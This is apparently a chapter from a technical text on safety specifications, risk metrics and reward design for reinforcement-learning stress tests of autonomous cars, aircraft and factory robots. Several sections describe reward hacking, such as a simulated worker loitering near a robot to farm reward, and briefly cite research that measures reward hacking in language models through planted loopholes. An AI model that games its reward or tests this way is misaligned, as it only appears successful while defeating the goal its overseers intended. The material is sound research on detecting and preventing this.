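A rule that is too broad fills the results with failures that engineers can't use. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* shows this with two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. A run counted as a failure if the lead car and a pedestrian, or the two cars, came within half a metre of each other. The search returned its maximum of 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier paper on the same kind of test, had listed a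 tighter definition of failure as future work.

The crosswalk researchers tightened the rule with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that specifies how a driver must respond when a situation becomes dangerous. It includes a minimum safe distance. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, this is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b),

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b the braking the rules require. The program marks each time step as improper if the situation is dangerous and the car doesn't respond as required. A collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps is above a chosen limit.

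In a test with one pedestrian, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions found under the original rule. Under the new rule, every collision included improper steps, and in most of them the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. The search's reward changed along with the rule, so both may have contributed. (Whether the car could have avoided a collision is a separate question, which testers can examine after the search.)

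The result also depends on the values in the formula. The researchers set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With their values for braking and acceleration (0.7 and 0.1 times gravity), a car travelling at 11.1 metres per second has a safe distance of about 9 metres. A response time of half a second would raise it to about 15 metres, so the situation would count as dangerous much earlier.

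A safety specification that is too narrow misses failures. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a driving network called TransFuser against six requirements. Three prohibit collisions with the vehicle in front, pedestrians and fixed objects, and the other three require the car to stay in its lane, arrive on time and obey traffic rules. Random testing found an average of 15.35 violations per session in a left-turn scenario, including 4.90 lane departures, and 5.30 in a right-turn scenario, including 1.75 late arrivals or broken traffic rules. A specification that covered only collisions would have missed about a third of the violations in each scenario.

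Even a well-chosen rule can fail because of how the program measures it. Giamattei and colleagues ran the same random search on a straight road with two ways of detecting collisions. The search found 6.20 violations per session with the simulator's collision sensor, but only 1.70 when a collision required the calculated distance between two objects to reach zero. In the logs, this distance often stayed slightly above zero when the sensor registered an impact. This kind of measurement difference changed the outcome of a published comparison between search methods.

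Checking too rarely can have a similar effect. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly past each other in opposite directions, on parallel paths 400 feet apart, at a relative speed of 800 feet per second. They are within 500 feet of each other for 600 feet of relative movement, which takes 0.75 seconds. A program that checks the distance once per second would miss a quarter of such near collisions.

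### Checking the rule itself

Formulas remove ambiguity, but people are not good at seeing what a formula allows. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people judged whether every plan that met a given specification would win a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time, with three answers to choose from. They did worst on faulty specifications that allowed their team to lose. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

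Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. In a follow-up study by Hurley et al. (2024), also titled *STL*, accuracy was 65%, and active learning exercises didn't significantly improve it.

Language models can now write many formulas correctly. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) tested models on linear temporal logic, a related language that describes the order of events but not exact times. Depending on the dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 translated 74% to 97% of robot instructions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra translated 73% to 96%. Both did worst on a dataset with unusual nested formulas.

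Asking a language model to translate a requirement several times doesn't always produce a correct translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six models on 15 requirements. All six translated some requirements correctly in all five attempts, but four got one requirement wrong every time.

Rules that are too loose are especially dangerous because they miss failures without any warning, whereas rules that are too strict raise false alarms that an engineer will notice. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which language models wrote the checks for software tests. Weak or missing checks came up in 38 of the studies and overly strict ones in 11, although these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs.

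A common safeguard is to discard any check that rejects behaviour known to be correct. This catches rules that are too strict but not those that are too loose. To catch loose rules, a tester also needs runs known to be unsafe. For the robot, these could include a collision at full speed, a glancing contact and a stop just before the worker reaches it. If the program labels any of these runs safe, the tester should correct the rule before starting the search.

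### The policy's training reward

The reward used to train a policy is not a reliable safety specification. It usually includes a penalty for accidents, but it also rewards progress, and enough progress can outweigh the penalty. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published driving rewards. Seven gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

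Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre on a one-kilometre trip and loses 100 points for a crash. A crash halfway leaves it with 400 points, while staying parked earns nothing. If the penalty is raised to 1,000 points, the same crash scores −500, which is worse than staying parked. But a completed trip earns 1,000 points, so this reward still favours driving if more than one trip in three succeeds and the rest crash halfway. Knox and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the nine published rewards. None required the car to drive more safely than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, though one of the rewards was for a racing game.

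A specification must therefore be separate from the training reward. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), a method for predicting safety violations while a policy is running, separates the two in the pole-balancing task. The policy earns one point for each time step in which the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. A run is unsafe if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, whatever the score. A policy can therefore fail the safety test with an almost perfect score, by balancing the pole for 199 steps and then crossing that limit, or pass it with a poor score, by dropping the pole after 20 steps near the centre.

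Comparing the reward with the specification can also help engineers decide what to repair. If the reward penalises the behaviour that violated the specification, further training may fix the fault. If it doesn't, as when the cart leaves the track, more training with the same reward may not help, and the engineers should change the reward first.

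## Choosing a risk metric

A safety specification labels a run safe or unsafe but doesn't measure how close a safe run came to failing. When failures are rare, almost every run is labeled safe, so the labels can't guide a search toward failures. Corso and colleagues warn that random search can then become intractable.

A graded risk metric can make the search for failures much shorter. Suppose a failure requires ten particular choices, each between two options. With only a yes-or-no label, a tester would have to try about 512 of the 1,024 possible sequences on average. If a metric also counted the correct choices, the tester could change one choice at a time, keep each change that raised the count, and reach the failure in at most 11 runs. Real metrics are less informative, and some lead the search away from failures.

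### What a good metric needs

A metric should agree with the specification at the boundary between safe and unsafe. Corso and colleagues use a cost c that falls as danger grows. It should be below a threshold ε exactly when the run violates the specification. Otherwise the search may keep returning to safe states that score as more dangerous than real failures.

The metric should also respond to small changes in a run that is still far from failure. The all-or-nothing risk function in the robot example does not, so it cannot guide the search toward failure.

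If a metric combines several quantities, they need comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the result. The metric should also be quick to compute, because the simulator may have to calculate it at every step of every run.

*Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes metrics for a single moment from metrics for a whole run. The risk function in the six-part definition covers a single moment, but a tester can extend it to a whole run by taking its highest value in that run.

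### Distance and time

*Miss distance* is the smallest distance between two objects during a run. It takes little computation and changes steadily even when the objects are far apart. If the specification forbids contact, miss distance also matches its boundary between safe and unsafe runs, because it reaches zero exactly when the objects touch.

Miss distance fits other specifications less well. Under the ACAS X rule, two aircraft are in a near collision when they are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Two aircraft at the same height and 480 feet apart meet this definition, but they would not if one were 120 feet directly above the other, even though the miss distance would be only a quarter as large.

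Distance also ignores speed. *Time to collision* (TTC), which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to Hayward in 1972, divides the gap by the closing speed. For a car with speed v₁ that follows another with speed v₂ at a gap g,

TTC = g / (v₁ − v₂).

The *deceleration rate to avoid a crash* (DRAC) is how hard the following car must brake if the car in front keeps its speed:

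DRAC = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2g).

The table compares a close, slow approach with two faster ones from further away.

| Situation | Gap | Closing speed | TTC | DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.06 m/s² |
| B | 30 m | 15 m/s | 2 s | 3.75 m/s² |
| C | 90 m | 30 m/s | 3 s | 5 m/s² |

Situation A is the most dangerous by distance, B by time to collision (TTC), and C by deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). If the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², braking will prevent a crash in A and B but not in C. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes ordering tests so that fewer driving policies stay safe in the more critical ones, which would put C first. But if the specification forbids driving within 3 metres of another car, only A violates it, so distance is the better metric.

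The best metric can therefore vary between scenarios for the same car. *SimFusion* (2026) even defines failure with different metrics, using a distance limit when a pedestrian crosses in front of the car and a TTC limit of 0.5 seconds when a vehicle cuts in.

TTC assumes that both road users keep their speed and heading. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) notes that TTC is undefined when they are not on a collision course, so using it alone to guide a search does not reward turning a wide miss into a narrow one. *Post-encroachment time* measures these misses as the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. The simulator can calculate it only after both have passed.

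### The safety index of 2020

Huck and colleagues combined distance and speed in their robot-cell test. Their safety index is

c_S = (d² + 1) × e^(−v),

where d is the distance between worker and robot and v is the speed of the fastest robot joint. A high index means a safe state, so the search received the inverse, 1/c_S, as its reward. The table uses metres and metres per second.

| State | d | v | c_S | 1/c_S | Violates the specification? |
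|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 3 m from a fast robot | 3 | 2 | 1.35 | 0.74 | no |
| Worker 1 m from a fast robot | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 3.69 | no |
| Worker touches a slow robot | 0 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.11 | **yes** |
| Worker touches a stationary robot | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no |

The index can score a safe state higher than a violation of the specification. Touching a slow robot is a violation, but it earns less than a third of the reward for standing a metre from a fast one, which is safe. No threshold on the index can therefore separate the violation from the safe states.

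The index also changes little near contact. At a fixed speed, closing the last 20 centimetres lowers it by only 4%. It therefore rewards the simulated worker for approaching a fast-moving robot but gives little reward for the final movement that causes the collision.

Even so, both guided searches clearly beat random search.

### Robustness

Any specification written in signal temporal logic (STL) has a metric called *robustness*. It is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it, and its size is the margin of satisfaction or violation. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) gives the usual rules for computing robustness, starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outward.

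| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x > c | x − c |
| x < c | c − x |
| ¬ψ | The robustness of ψ with its sign reversed |
| ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂ | The smaller of the two values |
| ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ | The larger of the two values |
| □ψ | The smallest value over the time interval |
| ◇ψ | The largest value over the time interval |

The aircraft rule is □¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100). The two comparisons give 500 − d_h and 100 − d_v, and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" reverses the sign, which leaves the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. "Always" then takes the lowest value over the run:

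ρ = min over t of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100).

| Second | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 220 | 700 | 120 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | **30** |
| 4 | 600 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 100 |

The robustness of this run is 30. The aircraft came within each limit at some point, but never within both at once. If their vertical distance at second 3 had been 80 feet, the two values at that second would have been −50 and −20, and the robustness would have been −20. Robustness is positive only if the run satisfies the specification and negative only if the run violates it, a property called *soundness*.

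### When one variable hides another

A sound robustness metric can still fail to guide a search. If two aircraft are 6,000 feet apart horizontally, the robustness at that moment is 5,500 whether their vertical distance is zero or 3,000 feet. Bringing them to the same height therefore doesn't lower the robustness, although a near collision requires it.

The choice of units can make this much worse. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, tested a simulated car with limits on speed and engine revolutions per minute. Robustness is the smaller of the two margins. The researchers multiplied the speed and its limit by various factors, which changes the numbers but not the physical problem, and counted how often Breach, an established falsification tool, found a violation in 30 attempts.

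| Speed multiplied by | Breach, average successes | Zhang and colleagues' method, average successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

With a large factor, the engine margin is usually the smaller one, so Breach gets little information about speed.

Zhang and colleagues' method runs a separate search for each limit instead of combining the two margins. It repeatedly chooses which search to continue, treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. Each search's score is the fraction by which it has reduced its margin, and the method favours the search with the higher score. If one search has cut the speed margin from 40 to 10 and the other has cut the engine margin from 1,000 to 900, their scores are 0.75 and 0.1. These scores don't depend on the units used.

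A simpler fix is to normalise the margins, for instance by dividing each by its limit. At 6,000 feet of horizontal distance, reducing the vertical distance from 3,000 to 1,200 feet then lowers the robustness from 29 to 11. Normalising can also change which moment looks most dangerous. In the five-second run, the values at seconds 3 and 4 become 0.3 and 0.2, so the lowest point moves from second 3 to second 4. Corso and colleagues point out that normalising by a variable's range requires knowing that range, which testers often don't know.

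*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) instead applies the function tanh to each margin, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. This stops very large margins from dominating, but it also flattens the metric far from failure. Margins of 30 feet and 3,000 feet would both become almost exactly 1, so a tester should rescale the margins before applying tanh.

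### Kinks and smoothing

Robustness also has *kinks*, points where its slope changes abruptly because a different variable or moment has become the smallest or largest. These cause trouble for methods that follow a gradient. One remedy replaces the minimum of two margins with a smooth approximation, such as

−(1/k) × ln(e^(−kρ₁) + e^(−kρ₂)).

With k = 1 and two margins of 0.5, this gives −0.19, which would count as a violation even though the run satisfies both conditions. With k = 10 it gives 0.43, close to the true minimum of 0.5, but the curve then bends almost as sharply as the original.

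Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no formula for "and" can avoid this compromise, because none can be sound, smooth everywhere and *idempotent* (combining a value with itself returns that value). Suppose one margin is zero and the other is positive. The result must be zero, because its sign has to change when the first margin's sign does. Starting from two zero margins, raising either one alone therefore leaves the result at zero, so a smooth formula has zero slope there in every direction. But idempotence requires that raising both margins by the same small amount raises the result by that amount, which is a slope of one.

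Masking is a more serious defect than the metric's kinks for most tests of learned policies, because the search usually treats the simulator as a black box and doesn't use the metric's gradient. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the kinks as one reason these derivative-free methods are common.

Taking the minimum over time has a similar drawback, since only the worst moment counts. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) compared the minimum with an additive version that also counts the rest of the run, and found that neither was always better. The additive version can distinguish two runs with the same worst moment, but a long and very safe start can cancel out a dangerous moment later.

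### Estimating the probability of failure

All these metrics describe the physical situation but not how the policy will react to it. In the robot example, suppose the robot is in cell 2 after two steps. The probability of a collision is only 0.01 if a walker is on the line, because the robot stops, and 0.08 if the walker is one step away. A distance metric would rate the first state as more dangerous.

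The probability of failure from the current state would therefore be a better guide. However, a network needs examples of failures to learn to estimate this probability, and engineers may have to retrain the network whenever they change the policy.

Simple physical measurements may not be enough for such an estimate. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) made small changes to driving runs without failures to see which would end in a collision, then trained classifiers to predict this from the lowest TTC, the distance and the relative speed. Depending on the scenario, only 12% to 41% of the encounters the classifiers flagged had led to a failure. In one scenario, failures occurred even where TTC had been above 30 seconds. A model with more information about the scene and the policy could do better.

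### Severity and proximity

A metric can measure how close a run is to failing or how harmful the failure would be. In situation C above, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² still hits the other car at a relative speed of 13.4 m/s. In situation A, a car that doesn't brake at all hits the other at 0.5 m/s. For the same two cars, the crash in situation C involves about 720 times as much impact energy.

A specification that forbids all collisions counts a minor bump and a serious crash as one failure each. A search that earns the same reward for both will tend to find whichever is easier to cause, so the tester could end up with hundreds of minor bumps and no serious crash.

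*CCFM* (2026) measures severity as the relative speed at impact. This speed is undefined until a collision happens, so it can't guide a search on its own. Negative robustness is not a good substitute. *SENTIL* (2026) interprets the magnitude of negative robustness as the severity of the violation, but in the aircraft rule, a robustness of −20 measures only how far the aircraft are inside the limits, regardless of their speed.

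Testers can use proximity to guide the search and severity to rank the failures afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calculates severity scores only from runs that violated a requirement. Testers who combine proximity and severity in one number have to decide how much distance offsets a given speed. The 2020 safety index makes this trade-off, so it rates a near approach to a fast robot as more dangerous than contact with a slow one.

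Ignoring severity matters most when one rule covers everything from a scratch to a fatal crash, and less when the specification already excludes harmless contact.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Driving tests show that the metric can change the kinds of failure a search finds even when the total barely changes. *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu et al., 2025) trained a test agent to drive other cars on a simulated highway and provoke collisions with a learned driving policy. It compared four versions that differed only in the reward metric, with 1,000 test runs each.

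| Metric | Collisions | Collisions in which the tested car ran into another |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 290 | 222 |
| Time to brake | 256 | 162 |
| DRAC | 290 | 205 |
| Safety regions | 287 | 270 |

The researchers designed the last metric themselves. It divides the road ahead of the tested car into three regions and gives extra weight to the middle one, where the car can still avoid a collision if it reacts promptly. Testing with three of the metrics produced almost the same number of collisions, but the share in which the tested car ran into another car ranged from 71% to 94%.

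The researchers treat those collisions as useful because they consider the tested car mainly responsible, but its responsibility is doubtful in some of them. With their own metric, when another car changed lanes, that car touched the lane line only 0.75 seconds before the collision on average. Their model assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of at most 4 m/s², so the tested car could have slowed by only about 1.8 m/s in that time.

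The low result for time to brake may also come from a sign error in the paper's formula. The time left before a car must brake is TTC − v/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the maximum braking deceleration. The paper's formula adds the second term instead of subtracting it, so for the same TTC it rates a faster approach as safer. If the experiment used that formula, the result is weak evidence about the metric itself.

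*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a new search method on the Apollo driving system and compares it with AV-Fuzzer, an existing tool guided by distance. The new method first looks for runs with many conflicts, where two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other, and then tries to turn these conflicts into collisions. In 1,600 search steps, AV-Fuzzer found an average of 302 collisions of 5 types, while the new method found 310 of 11 types. The methods also changed the other vehicles' behaviour differently, so the metric doesn't explain the whole gap. Without the search for conflicts, but with its other changes kept, the new method found 197 collisions of 7 types.

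Naziri and Stocco compared two ways of choosing which moments of a safe run to test further. One ranked moments by how close another road user came to the car, and the other also forecast whether their paths would cross. For a learned driver called InterFuser, the method with forecasts led to 93 collisions, compared with 30 for proximity alone. For TransFuser, proximity alone led to slightly more collisions, 34 compared with 28, but from more than twice as many moments.

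In two of the five TransFuser scenarios, testing with proximity found 12 collisions and testing with the forecasts found none. The proximity tests also had more moments to work with (131 against 46), which may explain part of the difference. But a tester using only the forecasts would still have recorded no failures in either scenario.

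## Turning the risk metric into a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards over a run, so the tester has to decide when and how often the test agent receives the risk metric's value. Suppose a metric runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only in a failure. In one run of five steps, the risk stays at 0.6 and there is no failure. In another, it is 0.1 for four steps and then 1. If the agent receives the metric at every step, its total reward is 3.0 for the harmless run and 1.4 for the failure. If it receives only the highest value in each run, its total reward is 0.6 for the harmless run and 1 for the failure.

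### A factory robot and a loitering worker

Huck and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2023 test of a mobile factory robot. The robot delivers parts, and its controller uses ceiling cameras to track the robot and a nearby worker. At each time step, the test agent chose the simulated worker's walking speed, up to 1.5 metres per second, and turning rate, up to 90° per second in either direction.

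Each test began from one of three initial states: the worker and the robot crossed paths at a right angle, approached each other head-on, or faced the same way with the robot behind. The robot had no laser scanner, a scanner with a radius of 1.25 metres, or one with a radius of 2 metres. For each of these nine combinations, the researchers compared three ways of choosing the worker's movements, with three random seeds each, for a total of 81 test runs. Each run was limited to 20,000 action sequences. A sequence ended when the robot reached its goal, when a collision violated the safety specification, or after 30 seconds.

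The risk metric has three cases:

- 100 × (1 + v_H v_R / (v_max,H v_max,R)) in a collision
- e^(−d) if the two are not touching and the robot is moving
- 0 otherwise

Here v_H and v_R are the speeds of the human and the robot, v_max,H and v_max,R are their maximum speeds, and d is the distance between them. A collision therefore scores between 100 and 200, and a near miss scores at most 1.

Two of the three methods used proximal policy optimization as the learning algorithm and the same risk metric, but different rewards. With the *accumulated reward*, the agent received the current risk at every time step. With the *maximum reward*, it received nothing until the last step, when it received the highest risk in the sequence. The third method chose movements at random, except that it avoided moves that would immediately hit a wall or another fixed obstacle.

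With the accumulated reward, the worker often learned to loiter. It walked in front of the robot, and the scanner triggered an emergency stop. The agent earned no reward while the robot was stationary, so the worker stepped out of the scanner's range, waited for the robot to start again and walked back in front of it. It repeated this until time ran out. In some tests this stalled the simulation so badly that the researchers added a rule to end any sequence in which the worker stayed in the scanner's range for too long without a collision. The rule reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers found no such behaviour with the maximum reward.

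The table shows the average runtimes in hours and minutes.

| Start | Scanner | Accumulated reward | Maximum reward | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | none | 47:47 | 33:49 | 29.2% |
| Crossing | 1.25 m | 42:13 | 34:23 | 18.6% |
| Crossing | 2 m | 47:50 | 25:34 | 46.6% |
| Head-on | none | 64:43 | 52:40 | 18.6% |
| Head-on | 1.25 m | 77:03 | 42:47 | 44.5% |
| Head-on | 2 m | 48:44 | 28:28 | 41.6% |
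| Overtaking | none | 52:51 | 37:24 | 29.2% |
| Overtaking | 1.25 m | 77:45 | 34:57 | 55.0% |
| Overtaking | 2 m | 50:16 | 19:41 | 60.8% |

The last column is calculated from the runtimes. It matches the published percentages except for the crossing start with the 2-metre scanner, where the published figure is 45.4%. Over all nine combinations, the maximum reward cut runtime by 39%. The reduction was 25% without a scanner, 43% with the small one and 50% with the large one, which fits the explanation that the worker was exploiting the scanner's stops. Runtime is only indirect evidence, though, because collisions also end sequences early, and the maximum reward led to more of them.

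It is hard to tell how many more. The paper reports that the maximum reward found more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations, and that the accumulated reward did so in 19. But it gets 27 by multiplying three starts, three scanner settings and three methods, and a comparison between two methods has only nine combinations of start and scanner setting. The researchers may have counted each of the three seeds separately, which would also give 27, but the paper doesn't explain this.

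The maximum reward made less difference to the variety of collisions. The researchers sorted collisions into nine types by direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. Without a scanner, only eight types are possible, and every method found all eight from every start. In the six combinations with a scanner, the maximum reward found 38 of a possible 54 types, the accumulated reward 37 and random sampling 35. These differences are too small to show that either reward produces more varied failures, and the study covers only one robot.

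### Why loitering pays

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as appearing successful under the evaluation signal while violating the intended objective. Huck and colleagues attribute reward hacking in simulated testing to faults or simplifications in the simulator and to a gap between the reward the designer wrote and the one the designer meant.

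A short calculation shows the gap in the accumulated reward. Assume a time step of 0.1 seconds, so that a 30-second sequence has 300 steps. A worker who stays 0.5 metres from a moving robot the whole time earns

300 × e^(−0.5) = 182.

A collision earns between 100 and 200 and ends the sequence, so loitering earns more unless both colliding objects are moving at close to full speed. Which one earns more also depends on the time step, which has nothing to do with danger. The same loitering would earn 364 with steps of 0.05 seconds, more than any collision, but only 91 with steps of 0.2 seconds, less than any collision.

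The agent could earn even more by loitering for almost 30 seconds and then causing a collision. The accumulated reward therefore encourages it to delay collisions, even when it has learned to cause them.

A working scanner makes it harder to stay so close to a moving robot. A worker who kept just outside a 1.25-metre range would earn at most 86 in 30 seconds, and one who kept just outside a 2-metre range would earn at most 41. Both are less than a collision is worth, but an agent may still prefer to keep its distance if it can't cause collisions reliably. A strategy that achieves a collision worth 150 in half of its attempts earns only 75 on average, leaving aside what the worker earns on the way.

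Discounting changes the calculation, because a reward that arrives k steps later counts only γᵏ times as much.

| Discount factor per step | Loitering for 30 seconds at 0.5 m | Collision after 5 seconds | Collision after 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 182 | 100 to 200 | 100 to 200 |
| 0.999 | 157 | 95 to 190 | 82 to 164 |
| 0.99 | 58 | 61 to 121 | 13 to 27 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that can cause a collision immediately has no reason to wait, because loitering forever at this distance is worth only 61. But a collision that takes 20 seconds to set up is then worth less than loitering, so a tester who relies on discounting to prevent loitering may miss hazards that develop slowly.

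The metric may contain another loophole. Under the safety specification, a worker walking into a stationary robot is not a violation, so the sequence continues after such contact. The paper doesn't specify whether the formula counts this contact as a collision. If it does, the worker could lean on a stationary robot and earn 100 at every time step, or 3,000 in three seconds. Huck and colleagues report no such behaviour, but a tester can prevent it by including the specification's exceptions in the metric.

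Reward hacking also occurs outside safety testing. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) analysed about 15,000 training episodes in 15 environments. How often hacking occurred depended on how frequently the agent received rewards and how closely those rewards matched the true goal. The strongest countermeasures reduced hacking by about 55%.

Roth and colleagues measure hacking in language models by planting loopholes in text games, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. A tester could adapt this by building a small scene with both a known collision and a safe way to stay close to the robot. If the agent learns to stay close, the tester should change the reward before running the full test.

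### Rewarding the maximum

The maximum reward removes the incentive to repeat a near miss, but it makes learning harder. The best action in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state, but under the maximum reward it also depends on the highest risk so far.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) illustrates this with a two-step problem in which only the higher of the two rewards counts. The first step always earns 6. The agent then chooses between a gamble that earns 12 or 0 with equal probability and a safer option that earns 9 or 7 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 9 on average, because a bad outcome still leaves the 6 from the first step, while the safer option is worth 8. An agent that ignored the first step would value the gamble at 6 and wrongly choose the safer option.

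The tester can solve this by adding the highest risk so far to the state. If h is that value before the current step, the agent receives

r = max(0, risk − h),

and h then rises to the new risk if the new risk is higher. The agent receives something only when the run becomes more dangerous than it has been before. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these increases add up to the maximum.

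| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk at every step | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Maximum at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Increases in the maximum | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Under this rule, the agent receives no reward when the risk reaches 0.6 for the second time, at step 4, so it can't collect more reward by lingering at a risk level it has already reached. It also gets immediate feedback on which actions increased the risk, which a single reward at the end would not provide.

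The totals agree only without discounting. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the maximum given at the end is worth 0.52, while the increases are worth 0.69 because some arrive earlier. Veviurko and colleagues discount each reward before taking the maximum. In this run, that gives 0.54, from step 2 rather than the more dangerous step 5. Testers who want the most dangerous moment to count fully should therefore avoid discounting.

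Experiments outside safety testing suggest that using the maximum directly is worth the extra effort. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while limiting its top speed. Agents with a penalty on top speed, applied through this rule, balanced speed and landing performance better than agents with a penalty on squared speed at every step. Veviurko and colleagues tested a chain of five states with a small reward on the way to a larger one. When they left out most of the training examples that reached the larger reward, an algorithm that maximised the highest reward learned the best policy much faster than one that maximised the sum of rewards. Safety tests present a similar problem when near misses are common and collisions are rare.

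### Sums that approximate a maximum

Some testers keep a sum but choose the reward so that the worst moment dominates it. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use

r = e^(−ρ) − 1,

where ρ is the robustness of the requirement at that moment. The idea comes from using the earlier smooth approximation of a minimum for all the moments of a run:

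min over t of ρₜ ≈ −ln( Σ e^(−ρₜ) ).

If one moment has a much lower robustness than the others, its term makes up most of the sum. But many moderately dangerous moments can outweigh a violation. Ignoring the −1 for now, a run that spends 300 steps at a robustness of 0.5 gets a reward of 182, just like the loitering worker. A run that spends 299 steps at a robustness of 5 and then violates the requirement with a robustness of −0.5 gets only 3.7.

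The approximation can be wrong by up to the logarithm of the number of steps, which is 5.7 for 300 steps. Multiplying the robustness by 20 inside the exponential reduces this error to 0.3. The loitering run then gets a reward of 0.01 and the violating run about 22,000. But the reward is almost zero until the run is very close to a violation, so it gives the search little guidance.

The −1 makes no difference to the ranking if all runs have the same length, as they do in Akazaki and colleagues' work. If runs can end early, it matters because every safe step earns a negative reward. Suppose a tester applied this reward to the factory robot and used distance in place of robustness. A worker who loitered 0.5 metres from the robot for 30 seconds would earn −118, while one who stayed 3 metres away and let the robot reach its goal in ten seconds would earn −95. An agent that had not yet found a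 collision would therefore learn to get out of the robot's way.

Despite its weaknesses, the reward worked on a simulated automatic transmission. Akazaki and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, one of which found a violation of each of nine requirements in at least 65% of attempts.

### Rewarding only the failure

The simplest reward ignores the risk metric and gives the test agent 1 if the run violates the safety specification and 0 otherwise. If the run ends at the first violation, the average return equals the probability that the test agent causes a failure. A safe run never earns more than a failure, so the test agent can cheat only by exploiting a fault in the specification or the simulator. If the run continues after a violation, the tester should give the reward only once, or the test agent may learn to stay in an unsafe state to collect it repeatedly.

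However, like any yes-or-no label, this reward gives the search no guidance until it has found a failure. If random actions caused a failure in only one of every million sequences, an agent limited to 20,000 sequences, as in the factory study, would have a 2% chance of seeing even one failure.

### The adaptive stress testing reward

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, so its reward has to account for likelihood as well as danger. Lee and colleagues define it in three cases:

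- R_E, the *event bonus*, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance
- log p(a | s) at every earlier step, where p is the likelihood of the test action

The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the likelihood of a run is a product. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the agent's return is

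G = R_E + Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ) for a failure,

G = −d + Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ) for a safe run.

All failures receive the same bonus, so the failure with the highest return is also the most likely one. For safe runs, the search uses the miss distance to determine which of them came closer to a failure.

In the robot and walker example, let d be the smallest distance between the two during the run. The walker waits with probability 0.8 and steps in each direction with probability 0.1.

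| Walker's actions | Outcome | Sum of logarithms | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait four times | safe, d = 2 | −0.89 | −2.89 |
| Toward, wait, wait, wait | safe, d = 1 | −2.97 | −3.97 |
| Toward, toward, wait, wait (run B) | safe, d = 1 | −5.05 | −6.05 |
| Toward, wait, wait, toward (run A) | collision | −5.05 | R_E − 5.05 |
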